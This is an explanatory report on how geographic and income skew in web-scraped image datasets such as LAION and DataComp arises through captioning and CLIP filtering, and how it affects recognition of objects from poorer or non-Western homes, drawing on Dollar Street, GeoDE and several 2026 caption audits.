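# Geographic and Economic Skew in Image Training Data and Its Effect on Model Judgment

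## How images reach a training set, and how a skewed set could affect judgment

Software that interprets photographs is trained on photographs, and the largest training sets come from the public web. These pictures show rich and English-speaking countries far more often than their populations would suggest. Since at least 2017, researchers have measured this skew and asked whether it makes models misread pictures from poorer or non-Western places.

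DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019), in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, ran a photograph of soap from a Nepalese home with an income of $288 a month through six recognition systems, including those of Microsoft, Google and Amazon. All six labeled it as food, with suggestions that included cheese, sweets and turmeric. For soap in a British home with an income of $1,890 a month, the labels included sinks, faucets and bathroom accessories, and IBM's Watson came closest with "soap dispenser". The British labels were also flawed, but the mistakes were at least things found in a bathroom.

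The error on the Nepalese soap could have had several causes. The training data may have held few pictures from homes like that one, or it may have held many that were labeled with other words. Following a picture from the camera to the model helps tell such explanations apart.

### From photograph to training set

Before a picture can reach a training set, someone has to take it and put it online. The United Nations agency for digital technologies, ITU (2026), estimates that 57% of people aged ten and over in low-income countries own a mobile phone, compared with more than 95% in high-income countries. The gap in internet use is much wider, at 32% compared with 93%. Worldwide, 82% of urban residents are online, compared with 63% of rural residents. Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *GeoDE*, point out that people have reasons to share exciting pictures but little reason to share mundane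 ones, so a picture of an ordinary cooking pot may never be posted, even where everybody has a phone.

Visitors, news agencies and charities also photograph poor countries, so a picture of a place may not come from anyone who lives there. This matters for reading the audits, because most of them rely on captions, which record the places people mention. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) states that its measure covers geographic references in text and does not reveal where photographs or contributors come from.

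Each image then needs a caption. Web-scraped datasets, which software gathers automatically from public pages for training, usually take it from the alt text, the short description that a page attaches to an image for screen readers and search engines. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe the best-documented example in *LAION-5B*. They started from Common Crawl, a public archive whose recent snapshots each cover around 3 billion web pages, and kept only images that had alt text. Each image and its alt text form an image-text pair. Images without alt text are left out, and *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) notes that many sites do not follow the accessibility guidelines that call for it.

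The LAION team then sorted the pairs by language. After all filtering, the dataset has 2.32 billion pairs in English, 2.26 billion in more than 100 other languages, and 1.27 billion with no clear language. Developers who train only on the English pairs lose much of the dataset's geographic coverage at this step. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) found that in the dataset's successor, South America accounts for 26.4% of the countries in Spanish captions and 1.8% of those in English captions.

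Filtering removed around 90% of the 50 billion image-text pairs that Schuhmann and colleagues originally collected. They discarded texts under five characters and images under 5 kilobytes. They then scored each remaining pair with CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well an image and a text match, and dropped English pairs below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26. DataComp, another large open collection, instead keeps the best-scoring 30% of its pool. Both methods use a model trained on web data to select the web data for the next model. If CLIP gives a low score to a photo of a clay hearth captioned "stove", the filter may remove the pair even though the caption is right.

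The model trains on the surviving pairs, and each one changes it slightly, so common kinds of picture shape it far more than rare ones. Outsiders usually don't know which pairs went into a commercial model. OpenAI never released the 400 million pairs used to train CLIP, which is partly why the LAION team built its own collection. Audits therefore examine open datasets, and their findings apply to closed models only by analogy. LAION has since replaced LAION-5B with Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of about 5.5 billion pairs that omits 2,236 links to suspected child abuse material, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025).

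### Poor countries and poor households

Geographic skew means too few pictures from some countries, and economic skew means too few from poor households, wherever they are. The two overlap heavily, but there are poor homes in the United States and rich ones in Nigeria. A collection with equal numbers of pictures from every country could still show only middle-class flats in capital cities.

Caption audits can measure geographic skew. Basu and colleagues, for instance, report that the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada together account for 48.0% of captions with an identifiable location. Captions almost never give a household's income, so these audits mostly miss economic skew.

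Tests of models can separate the effects of country and household income if both are recorded. DeVries and colleagues repeated their analysis on 2,221 photographs from India alone, and accuracy still rose with household income, so country alone cannot explain the differences. Greene, Josyula and colleagues (2024), in *Digital divides in scene recognition*, entered family income and national development into the same statistical model, and also found the pattern within the United States. *Uplifting Lower-Income Data* (2024) classifies each picture by both the household's income and the World Bank's income group for the country.

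### What the models do, and how researchers score them

An image classifier scores every label on a fixed list and outputs the one with the highest score. A classifier trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cannot name anything outside those categories.

A contrastive model such as CLIP has no fixed list. It converts an image into a vector (a row of numbers), does the same for a text, and learns from image-text pairs to make the vectors of matching pairs point in similar directions. The measure of similarity is the cosine, cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u||v|): multiply the two vectors number by number, add up the products, and divide by the product of the vectors' lengths. Suppose a photograph of a cooking fire has the vector (3, 4), whose length is 5. Three candidate texts then score as follows:

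- "a photo of a stove", (5, 0): (3×5 + 4×0) / (5×5) = 0.60
- "a photo of a campfire", (0, 5): (3×0 + 4×5) / (5×5) = 0.80
- "a photo of a shoe", (4, −3): (3×4 − 4×3) / (5×5) = 0

The model's answer is "campfire", even if a family cooks on that fire every evening.

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, and real CLIP scores sit in a narrow band. *Bridging the Digital Divide* (Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea, 2023) used CLIP to compare household photographs with prompts such as "This is a photo of a toilet". The average score was 0.233 for the poorest quarter of images and 0.256 for the richest. Both averages fall below LAION's cut-off of 0.28, but the filter would not necessarily delete most of these pictures, because alt text is usually more specific than a one-word label. Scores also can't be compared across versions of CLIP, since the same poor-household images averaged 0.321 with a larger version.

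In zero-shot testing, a model gets no training examples for the task and usually classifies an image by comparing it with candidate texts. CLIP raised zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 11.5% to 76.2%, which is why so much later work builds on it.

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in text. An image encoder, often a contrastive one, typically passes its output to a language model. The answer depends on both the training images and a large amount of training text, and an error can come from either.

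The usual metrics are top-1 accuracy, which counts only the model's first guess, and top-5 accuracy, which accepts a correct label anywhere in the first five. Watson's five labels for the British soap began with "gas tank" and ended with "soap dispenser", so it fails on top-1 but could pass on top-5 if the judge is lenient. DeVries and colleagues had human annotators, all based in the United States, decide whether a guess matched, while other researchers require an exact label. These differences make percentages from different papers hard to compare, so it is safer to interpret the income gap, the difference in one model's accuracy between high-income and low-income homes, within a single study.

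### Dollar Street and GeoDE

Nearly all the evidence on income comes from Dollar Street, a project of the Swedish foundation Gapminder. Its photographers spend up to a day in each home and photograph a set list of things, such as toothbrushes, beds and stoves. Gaviria Rojas, Diamos and colleagues, who prepared the version for machine learning, explain in *The Dollar Street Dataset* that professionals and volunteers took the photographs, often with a local helper, and that the families were not paid. Greene and colleagues call the pictures "user-submitted", which does not fit this account. The machine learning version has 38,479 images from 404 homes in 63 countries, under 289 topics. Coverage is uneven, with 4,704 images from India and 45 from Canada. Image resolution differs little between regions, so poor cameras are unlikely to explain poor accuracy, though poor lighting still could.

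"Income" here means monthly consumption, including the value of food such as rice that a family grows and eats itself. Gapminder converts the total to US dollars, adjusts for differences in purchasing power between countries, and divides by the number of "adult equivalents" in the household. The head of the household counts as 1, each further adult as 0.5 and each child as 0.3. A couple with one child who consume $900 a month therefore have an income of $500 ($900 divided by 1.8). Incomes range from about $27 to $19,671, with a median of $685 across the images.

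These income figures are rough. Gapminder's *How the Household’s Incomes on Dollar Street are calculated* suggests that the true value could easily be 25% higher or lower, and that errors are larger for the poorest. According to the same page, when a reported income seemed wrong, staff sometimes adjusted it based on belongings visible in the photographs, so that no family with a car appears below $240. In those cases the income label partly depends on how the home looks, which builds in some of the link between income and appearance. This probably affects few homes, and using broad income groups should remove most of the effect.

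Published sizes for Dollar Street also differ, mainly because the website keeps growing. DeVries and colleagues worked with 264 homes in 54 countries. *Predicting Economic Welfare with Images on Wealth* (2022) counted 430 families in 66 countries and 44,581 photographs, and the directory Civic Tech Field Guide (2025) lists 469 families in 67 countries. The research version is smaller than the website because its curators removed incomplete records and homes whose consent forms did not fully meet newer privacy rules. Other researchers scraped the site themselves, as in *Classification for everyone* (2023), which has about 30,000 images and 131 classes after merging similar ones. Researchers also use different subsets of the images, so two accuracy figures "on Dollar Street" can be based on quite different pictures. DeVries and colleagues dropped abstract classes such as "most loved item" and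 kept 20,455 images, while Gaviria Rojas and colleagues tested models on the 21,536 whose topics matched an ImageNet category.

To build the GeoDE dataset, Ramaswamy and colleagues paid more than 4,500 people, through the crowdsourcing company Appen, to photograph objects around them. The dataset has 61,940 images in 40 classes, spread about evenly over Africa, the Americas, East Asia, Europe, Southeast Asia and West Asia. Each photo had to show a single, well-lit, unobstructed object that filled at least a quarter of the frame. These requirements remove many irrelevant differences between photos that complicate comparisons between regions.

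GeoDE has limitations. It does not record income, and people who do paid tasks on a phone app are unlikely to come from the poorest homes. Most images in each region come from three or four countries; for Africa these are Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa. The researchers also picked classes that they expected to look different around the world, so a gap between regions on GeoDE may overstate the gap for objects in general. Too few people sent in photos of stoves until the team redefined a stove as any electric, gas or induction cooking surface. Read literally, that definition excludes the wood and charcoal fires on which many poor families cook.

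### Four routes from skew to error

The simplest way a skewed training set could affect a model's judgment is by containing very few images of an object. In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) relabelled Dollar Street by what objects are for, then looked for the 100 least frequent objects, such as the calabash and the earthen pot, in the class lists of seven datasets. ImageNet listed 8 of them, GeoDE listed none, and Open Images, which has nearly 20,000 classes, listed 61. A class list is only a proxy for a dataset's contents, since a web-scraped dataset may contain thousands of calabashes that no list mentions. Dataset audits can count these objects directly, but a count alone does not show that scarcity caused a particular mistake.

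An object can also be common in the data but look different in some homes. The clearest example in *Bridging the Digital Divide* is toilet paper, where the pictures under that topic include leaves, grass and newspaper. Surroundings can differ too, as when a toothbrush appears in a home without a bathroom. For *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), annotators compared about 14,000 Dollar Street images with three typical pictures of the same class and marked how each image differed, using a list of sixteen factors. The typical pictures were the ones that an existing model classified correctly with the most confidence, so the method can show which visual differences from those pictures accompany errors.

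The way objects are named can also affect test results. Dollar Street's photographers tagged things by function, so a pot that keeps food cool is labeled "refrigerator", and a piece of charcoal from Malawi is labeled "toothpaste". A model that correctly identifies the charcoal is marked wrong. *Atlas* found an average mismatch of 38.25% between topic labels and the objects in the pictures, but it relied on GPT-4o to detect them, so the exact figure deserves some caution. Even so, a fair part of the measured income gap could come from the test's labels. Language adds a separate problem in training. DeVries and colleagues searched Flickr for the same nouns in English and Hindi and got visibly different pictures of weddings and spices. Datasets that start from English words miss the Hindi results, along with things for which English has no word.

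Finally, a model may identify everything in a picture correctly but lack information about the local convention. People may use a metal basin for bathing in one place and the same kind of basin for storing food in another. Whether food in a basin looks clean or careless is a normative judgment, a verdict that something is acceptable, offensive, safe or good, and it depends on rules that a photograph rarely shows. More photographs of basins might help little, since much of a vision-language model's information about customs presumably comes from text. Researchers can study this route only by asking people who live with the convention and comparing their answers with the model's.

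Benchmark comparisons measure the size of a gap but don't identify its cause, because different causes can produce the same wrong label. Tests of systems in use show whether errors reach users, but the testers usually have no access to the training data. Training experiments give the most direct evidence of cause because they change the data and hold the rest fixed. They are expensive at full scale. Schuhmann and colleagues, for example, used a supercomputer to train their own versions of CLIP. Smaller experiments train a finished model further on a few thousand added pictures, which can show that new data corrects an error but doesn't establish what caused it.

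## Audits of where the images come from

If a tourist from Germany photographs a beach in Kenya and an American travel company puts the picture on its website, the picture can reasonably be said to come from any of the three countries. Each country matters for a different reason. The place shown determines whether the training data includes Kenyan beaches at all. The photographer's home influences which parts of Kenya get photographed. The website influences the caption, since a travel company writes for customers abroad.

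Most audits identify the place an image shows from the place named in its caption. Basu and colleagues do this, as do Nayeem and Rafiei in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* and Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. Their methods would assign the tourist's picture to Kenya if its caption read "beach holidays in Kenya", but could not place it if the caption read "white sand and palm trees". A named place can also mislead, because a "French kitchen" in a catalogue may be in Ohio.

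Neither captions nor the GPS coordinates that some cameras store indicate where a photographer lives. A tourist's photo taken in Kenya, for example, would have Kenyan coordinates. Basu and colleagues cite *Flickr Africa* (Naggita, LaChance and Xiang, 2023) for the finding that web-scraped pictures from African countries often reflect Western perspectives more than local ones. Africa's share of captions is therefore probably higher than its share of photographers.

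Web addresses are weak evidence of a website's country. An address ending in .jp suggests Japan, but .com is used all over the world. Basu and colleagues rejected addresses as too noisy, though an earlier audit had used them together with text.

### ImageNet and Open Images in 2017

In that earlier audit, *No Classification without Representation* (2017), Shankar, Halpern and colleagues at Google examined ImageNet and Open Images, a collection of about 9 million links to freely licensed pictures. Neither dataset records countries, so the team inferred them from text, other context and information attached to the web addresses. The inferred locations are therefore a mix of the places shown in the pictures and the locations of the websites. The team could assign a country to roughly 2 million of the Open Images pictures and a smaller proportion of ImageNet's 14 million.

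Around 45% of the geolocated images in ImageNet and just over 32% of those in Open Images came from the United States. 60% of the Open Images sample came from six countries in North America and Europe. About 1% of the images in each dataset came from China and about 2% from India, although more than a third of the world's people lived in those two countries.

Shankar and colleagues also checked whether models trained on these datasets did worse on pictures from elsewhere. They asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find web pictures of bridegrooms from their own communities. A classifier trained on ImageNet often labeled these pictures "chain mail", a kind of armor. The people in Hyderabad also struggled to find local examples for some labels, such as "infielder", a baseball position. In a second test, with pictures from several countries, a model trained on Open Images was consistently confident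 about American bridegrooms but much less consistent about those from Ethiopia and Pakistan.

This links a skewed dataset to uneven performance, but it can't establish that the country shares caused the errors, because the team had no model trained on a balanced dataset for comparison. The test may also understate the problem, because the helpers used web search, which relies partly on image classifiers and so may have missed the pictures that classifiers handle worst.

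### From a caption to a country

ImageNet and Open Images are small by current standards. In February 2026, Basu and colleagues audited three much larger collections of image-text pairs: the English part of Re-LAION-5B, DataComp1B, and CC12M, a set of 12 million pairs from Google.

1. The team chose 20 everyday things and sampled up to a million captions per dataset for each. The list runs from houses, kitchens and toilets to roads, beaches, flags and wedding dresses.
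2. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, extracts the place name from each caption. It answers "no" if the caption has none, or has only a vague region such as "Caribbean".
3. Software looks the name up in GeoNames, a gazetteer (a directory of places), and retrieves the ten closest matches with their countries.
4. The language model reads the caption again alongside these candidates and picks a country. It has to work out from context whether "Cambridge" is in England or Massachusetts, and whether "Buffalo" is a place at all.
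5. An image classifier discards pictures that don't show the thing in question, such as a portrait of a family whose caption mentions their house.

The team measured steps 2 to 4 by precision (the share of the method's country labels that are correct) and recall (the share of captions with a known country that the method labels correctly). On 5,000 hand-labeled LAION captions, precision was 0.91 and recall was 0.93. When the team inserted about 57,000 place names from around the world into real captions, precision was 0.97 and recall was 0.91. Simply searching these captions for names in the gazetteer gave a precision of 0.24, because many ordinary words are also town names.

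A third test used 1,665 Wikipedia sentences about ten countries with small economies, including Botswana, Tajikistan and Yemen. Precision was 0.95 and recall 0.91, so the method does not obviously fail on places that are rare in the data. But Wikipedia sentences are tidier than alt text, so real captions from these countries may be harder.

A precision of 0.91 means that nine labels in a hundred are wrong. That error rate is too low to make a balanced dataset look as if three countries had nearly half the captions, but it could badly distort the figure for a country whose true share is a tenth of a percent. The results are therefore much more reliable for continents and large countries than for the ranking of countries with the smallest shares.

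The team trained the classifier in step 5 on a separate set of about 600 pictures of each thing, drawn from a wide range of regions and income groups. Three crowdworkers judged each picture. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.88, compared with 0.69 for CLIP without extra training.

### Country shares, by object and by language

African countries account for 3.8% of the captions that the method could place and South American countries for 1.8%, compared with 48.0% for the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. In the English part of Re-LAION, Oceania has a larger share than Africa (4.4% compared with 3.7%), although Africa has more than 30 times as many people.

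The three datasets share 12 of their 15 most frequent countries, and the top 15 account for 70.8% to 77.2% of placed captions, depending on the dataset. Google collected CC12M with its own crawlers, while the other two datasets come from Common Crawl, so the skew is unlikely to be specific to one archive. All of these figures describe the datasets after filtering, which can change country shares.

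The regional shares behind these averages vary widely by object. In Re-LAION, Europe accounts for 60.8% of placed houses and North America for 22.0%, but North America accounts for 68.8% of valleys. Asia has the largest share of jewelry, at 39.6%. Commercial captions probably explain part of this variation. One caption in the sample advertises a four-bedroom detached house in Rochester, and British property websites may produce many like it. The audit's results therefore partly reflect which countries' estate agents include place names in their alt text.

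Basu and colleagues translated captions in four other languages into English and repeated the analysis on them. The shares below are percentages of placed captions in Re-LAION, averaged over the objects with enough captions.

| Caption language | North America | South America | Europe | Asia | Africa | Oceania |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.8 | 1.6 | 30.8 | 16.7 | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| Spanish | 18.0 | 26.4 | 40.9 | 11.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
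| Greek | 20.2 | 3.6 | 47.4 | 21.6 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Japanese | 14.7 | 1.4 | 10.3 | 70.4 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Hindi | 2.8 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 92.6 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Each language brings in pictures of the places where people speak it, which is one reason to train on multilingual captions. But adding languages does not necessarily raise every region's share. Africa's share stays between 1.0% and 3.8% in every row, and the team tested no African language. The Hindi figures cover only five of the 20 objects, because the rest had fewer than the minimum of 1,000 captions. Translation errors could affect all four of these rows.

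### A second audit, with far fewer American captions

Nayeem and Rafiei also published a count in 2026, which at first seems to contradict this one. In DataComp1B, which both teams examined, they assign 13.55% of placed captions to the United States. Basu and colleagues give North America as a whole 33.6% of the same dataset. Nayeem and Rafiei's American share is also low in their other four collections:

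- 9.99% in CC12M
- 14.59% in the English part of WIT, which comes from Wikipedia
- 16.30% in COYO-700M, which comes from Common Crawl
- 21.18% in RedCaps, which comes from the discussion site Reddit

Their method uses fixed rules instead of a language model. A program searches each caption and its accompanying text for country names (3,036 entries), adjectives such as "French" and "Japanese" (83 entries), and cities (294 entries). A country gets 4 points for its name, 3 for an adjective and 2 for a city, and the program assigns the caption to the country with the most points. "French restaurant in Tokyo" scores 3 for France and 2 for Japan, so it counts as France.

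The treatment of American place names is probably the main reason for the gap. Basu and colleagues instruct their language model to assign every American state and city to the United States. Nayeem and Rafiei do not mention states when describing their list, and its 294 entries cannot cover many American towns. Americans often write "Boulder, Colorado" without adding the country, and a program with neither name on its list drops that caption from the count. Some captions would go to the wrong country, since "Taos, New Mexico" contains the word "Mexico".

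This effect could be large. In a hypothetical set of 100 captions that name a place, 40 name an American one. If the program recognizes 10 of those 40 and 45 of the other 60, the measured American share is 10 out of 55, or 18%, instead of the true 40%.

The two teams also sampled different captions. Basu and colleagues used only captions for 20 kinds of object, several of which (houses, apartments, hotels) are typical of listings that name a town. Nayeem and Rafiei did not restrict their audit to particular objects. Their samples also seem to be small. Canada, China, Germany and India have two captions each in RedCaps, as do Bangladesh and Ethiopia in COYO-700M. The American share differed by more than five points between two samples of English WIT (14.59% and 20.0%).

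The two audits' results are much closer for broad regions. Europe, North America and Oceania together account for 60.9% to 76.5% of placed captions in Nayeem and Rafiei's five datasets. Adding up the same continents in Basu and colleagues' results gives 72.3% to 78.0%. The audits differ mainly on how much of this share belongs to the United States, and the method that recognizes American towns is more trustworthy on that question.

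In the second audit, Iceland, which has about 400,000 people, is the most frequent country in CC12M, with 10.24% of placed captions. This looks like a mistake. In their appendix, Nayeem and Rafiei suggest repeated websites, habits of writing alt text or clusters of similar content as possible reasons. A simpler explanation may be that the program counts the English word "island" as a mention of Iceland. Their list of country names covers ten languages, including German, in which Iceland is "Island", and the program converts text to lower case before matching.

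Basu and colleagues' results for CC12M support this suspicion: the United States and the United Kingdom took the top two places, even though "island" was one of the 20 search words. The explanation is still a guess, because the same error should also inflate Iceland's share in the other four datasets, where it does not come first. CC12M may contain an unusual number of island captions or a real cluster of Icelandic pages. Running the program again without the German names would settle the question. Removing Iceland would raise the American share of CC12M only to about 11%.

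Girrbach and colleagues used a similar method on LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller LAION dataset, and got yet another ranking of countries. They counted captions containing a country's name, a common synonym or the matching adjective. China comes first with 1,779,961 captions, followed by France with 1,713,622, the United States with 1,674,653 and India with 1,591,710. The United Kingdom is eleventh, with 662,397.

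These counts probably reflect how words are used as much as where pictures come from. "French" appears in captions for doors, bulldogs and manicures, and "China" may appear in captions for porcelain or factory goods. When Girrbach and colleagues kept only pictures in which software had detected a person, the United States moved up to first place with 603,457, barely ahead of India with 601,939. Fewer than a quarter of the China pictures contain a person, compared with 36% of the American ones. That would be consistent with many of the China pictures being product photographs, although the team did not test this.

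Country names are also rare in captions. The ten countries that Girrbach and colleagues list together have about 11.5 million captions, or 3% of the roughly 376 million pairs the team could still download. A method that recognizes only country names and adjectives therefore relies on a small and unusual part of the dataset.

### The link with GDP

Both 2026 audits find that countries with larger economies appear more often. Basu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.82 between a country's frequency and its GDP, the total value of what its economy produces. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.) Nayeem and Rafiei find an average of 0.78 over their five datasets. These correlations can be similar even though the audits found different American shares, because a correlation over a hundred or so countries depends mostly on their general order and very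 little on any one country's exact share.

Total GDP measures the size of an economy, not how rich its people are. India, for example, has a very large economy but low average incomes. In Re-LAION, the correlation between how often a country appears and its GDP per person is only 0.22, and the correlation with population is 0.26. Basu and colleagues conclude that "wealthier countries" appear more often, but "larger economies" would describe their result better.

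Nayeem and Rafiei's regressions show the same pattern. A country's share of GDP accounts for 61% of the variation in its share of captions (both on a logarithmic scale), compared with 35% for tourist arrivals, 25% for population, 21% for GDP per person and 11% for the percentage of people online. Adding any one of these to GDP raises the figure to 63% at most. They also compared English Wikipedia captions with a balanced sample in French, German, Spanish and Japanese. The American share fell from 20.0% to 8.5%, but the ten largest economies still had 53.5% of the placed captions.

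Nayeem and Rafiei present these figures only as associations. A plausible mechanism is that a larger economy has more hotels, shops and property for sale, and more businesses that advertise them online. If so, the link with GDP partly reflects how much businesses advertise online.

The correlation with GDP is at least 0.8 for 13 of the 20 objects, but it is weak for some, such as houses in Re-LAION (0.28).

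### What share would be proportionate?

A country with few beaches should have few beach pictures, so a low share isn't always a sign of skew. For eight of the 20 objects, Basu and colleagues compared each country's share of the pictures with an estimate of its share of the actual objects. They call a country overrepresented if its share of the pictures is at least 1.5 times that estimate, and underrepresented if it is less than 1/1.5 (about 0.67) times the estimate.

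Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pictures of houses with known locations, and a country has 2% of the world's households. Its proportionate share would be 200 pictures. The country counts as overrepresented at 300 or more pictures and underrepresented at 133 or fewer. With 150, it counts as neither, even though it is 50 pictures short of its share.

On average, 33.8% of countries are underrepresented in Re-LAION and 32.4% are overrepresented. For images of houses, 47.5% are underrepresented and 14.5% are overrepresented. The United States is consistently overrepresented, while Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti are among the countries that are often underrepresented. Each country counts equally in these percentages, so they do not show how many people live in the underrepresented countries.

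Some of the reference data are much better than others. The number of households and the length of the road network are sensible standards for houses and roads. For cars, the team used vehicles per person. By that measure alone, Luxembourg and the United States should have similar shares of car pictures, although the United States has about 500 times as many people. For jewelry, the team used exports, which reflect where companies make and trade it more than where people wear it. The finding that 70.8% of countries are overrepresented for jewelry therefore deserves little weight.

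### Number of pictures and variety

A thousand nearly identical pictures of a country may teach a model less than a hundred varied ones. To measure variety, Basu and colleagues use the Vendi score, which estimates how many truly different pictures a collection contains. They convert each picture to a vector with CLIP, calculate the similarity of every pair, and put the results in a table with one row and one column per picture. They divide this table by the number of pictures and compute its eigenvalues, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, which add up to 1. The score is

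exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

If any two pictures in a collection are either identical or have a similarity of zero, each nonzero eigenvalue is the share of the collection that belongs to one group of identical pictures. Two copies of a picture of a mountain road and two of a picture of a city street give eigenvalues of 0.5 and 0.5, and a score of 2. With three copies of the road and one of the street, the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, and the score drops to about 1.75. Four identical pictures score 1, and four completely different ones score 4.

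Re-LAION has 715 placed pictures of roads in Norway and 274 of roads in Mexico, but Norway scores 8.82 and Mexico 13.98. The Norwegian captions are mostly about mountains, scenery and bridges. The Mexican captions cover a wider range of subjects, including police and migrants, and the Mexican pictures show more people and cars. Some of this variety appears to come from news coverage of trouble, so Mexico's higher score does not necessarily mean the dataset portrays Mexican roads better.

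Countries with more pictures tend to have more varied ones, with an average rank correlation of 0.54 in Re-LAION and 0.67 in DataComp1B. However, the scores cover only cases where a country had more than 100 pictures of an object, which leaves out many of the countries with the least data. CLIP may also measure this variety poorly. If it learned little about ordinary homes in Chad, it might score very different ones as similar.

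Basu and colleagues then asked Stable Diffusion v1.3, an image generator trained on LAION's English image-text pairs, for 250 pictures of each object in each country. The cars it generated for India look old and dilapidated. The real Indian cars in the dataset are much more varied, so a shortage of Indian pictures can't fully explain the stereotype.

The sample has 30,818 pictures of kitchens from the United States and 144 from Morocco, yet the generated Moroccan kitchens are more varied (2.52 compared with 1.67). Some of the generated Moroccan pictures show outdoor kitchens and some contain no kitchen, so part of the variety comes from mistakes. The prompts were also shorter and plainer than most real captions, which may make all the generated pictures more uniform. These results apply only loosely to systems that interpret photographs, because image generators are a different kind of system.

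### What captions leave out

More than half of the captions contain no clue to the country. Basu and colleagues call these captions location-underspecified. They make up 55.1% of the English Re-LAION sample, 57.6% of DataComp1B and 58.0% of CC12M. The average for the four other languages is 60.3%.

Captions that can't be matched to a country could have a different mix of origins from those that can. Someone in Ohio may caption a picture "our new kitchen", while a travel writer may write "a kitchen in Morocco". If this is common, the true American share is higher than the measured one. Property listings have the opposite effect, because they almost always name a town. The audits cannot show which effect is larger.

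Captions are most often underspecified for indoor scenes. In Re-LAION, 83.0% of kitchen captions, 84.8% of living room captions and 87.9% of toilet captions are underspecified, compared with 16.8% for hotels and 12.8% for islands. The kitchens whose location can be identified are also an odd selection, including one from a caption for a countertop supplier in Calgary. Dollar Street consists largely of household objects and rooms, so the audits provide the least information about the kinds of scene researchers most often use to test models on poor homes.

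Auditors cannot yet reliably work out where pictures were taken from the pictures alone. Basu and colleagues tested GeoCLIP, a model built to locate photographs, on pictures whose captions named a country. It chose the right country for 60% of hills but only 20% of kitchens and 19% of toilets, and the right continent for only half of the kitchens. The largest commercial models are better at locating photographs, but running them on millions of pictures is expensive, and auditors could not check the answers because web-scraped datasets don't record true locations.

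Household income, which captions almost never mention, is even harder to determine. Researchers can compare a photograph's GPS coordinates, if it has them, with a map of local wealth, but these maps describe neighborhoods or districts, so researchers cannot use them to distinguish a rich home from a poor one next door. Web-scraped captions also rarely include coordinates.

Developers have used the datasets that Basu and colleagues examined to train models such as Stable Diffusion and Qwen-VL, a vision-language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The training data of the leading models remain closed, as Ishita Deshmukh points out in a commentary for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. The three English datasets are so similar that any large English-language scrape of the web probably has much the same skew. But a company can also license or commission photographs, or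 give some countries extra weight in training, and outsiders cannot check whether it has.

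## How automatic filtering changes the mix

The 2026 audits counted captions in datasets that the builders had already filtered, so part of the skew could come from the filters rather than the web. A filter would leave the mix unchanged if it removed the same fraction of images from every country and every kind of home. The evidence suggests that real filters remove different fractions, though the size of the effect is hard to estimate.

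### Why dataset builders filter

Much of the text attached to web images describes them badly. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists mismatched text, boilerplate, spam and duplicates among the usual problems. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Agnew and colleagues) cites a survey of the home pages of the million most popular websites by the accessibility organization WebAIM, which found that 22.1% of the images had no alt text and 10.9% of those with alt text had useless words such as "blank". Site owners also write alt text to attract search engines, so a shop might attach a list of its products to a picture of its logo.

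Nobody can check billions of image-text pairs by hand, so dataset builders keep only those whose CLIP score exceeds a cut-off. The right cut-off depends on the version of CLIP. In DataComp's pool, keeping the top 30% of pairs requires a cut-off of 0.281 with a smaller version and 0.243 with a larger one.

The CLIP score depends on CLIP's own training data. OpenAI gathered that data by searching for image-text pairs whose text matched about 500,000 queries, with at most 20,000 pairs per query. The cap stops very common subjects from dominating the data, but it doesn't add pictures of subjects that people rarely post. A correctly captioned picture can therefore fail the filter because it looks unlike the training pictures paired with those words.

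### Household income and CLIP scores

In 2023, Nwatu and colleagues used Dollar Street to measure how often CLIP gives correct labels low scores. CLIP score had a moderate rank correlation with household income (0.35). About 75% of pictures from the lowest income range scored below 0.25.

The University of Michigan's *Biases in large image-text AI model favor wealthier, Western perspectives* (2023) gives examples from this study. For the label "light source", images of electric lamps from richer homes typically score higher than images of kerosene lamps from poorer ones. For "refrigerator", an image of a built-in appliance scores 0.29 and one of an ordinary fridge-freezer 0.26, while a wooden container on a dirt floor scores 0.20 and a row of clay jugs 0.19.

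The clay jugs are weak evidence of how a filter behaves, because a website is unlikely to caption them "refrigerator". The lamp is a fairer test, since a kerosene lamp is clearly a light source, but its real alt text would probably be "kerosene lamp", which might score well. The results apply best to things that people call by the same name everywhere, such as beds and toilets.

Nwatu and colleagues also ran a test that works much like a filter. For each topic, they ranked every picture in the collection by its score and kept the highest-scoring ones, up to the number that truly showed the topic. This left out 86.5% of the correct pictures from the poorest quarter. For toilets, it kept more than 80% of the pictures from the richest quarter but fewer than 15% of those from the poorest.

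A web filter is less harsh, because it applies one cut-off to all pairs instead of ranking the pictures of each topic against each other. With the larger version of CLIP, the average score of Dollar Street pictures was 0.259 for the poorest quarter and 0.295 for the richest. Both averages are above DataComp's cut-off of 0.243, so a typical picture from either group would pass the filter if its alt text resembled the researchers' prompts. But the poorest quarter's average is only 0.016 above the cut-off, compared with 0.052 for the richest, so more of its pictures probably fall below it.

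### How a gap in scores becomes a gap in numbers

In two hypothetical groups of correctly captioned pictures, filter scores follow bell curves with the same spread, but the second group's average is 0.3 standard deviations lower. A cut-off that keeps 30% of the first group keeps only 20.5% of the second, because it lies 0.524 standard deviations above the first group's average and 0.824 above the second's.

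The table repeats the calculation for a looser and a stricter filter. The figures in the last column apply if the second group made up 10% of the pictures before filtering.

| Kept from the first group | Kept from the second group | Second group's share after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38.2% | 7.8% |
| 30% | 20.5% | 7.1% |
| 10% | 5.7% | 5.9% |

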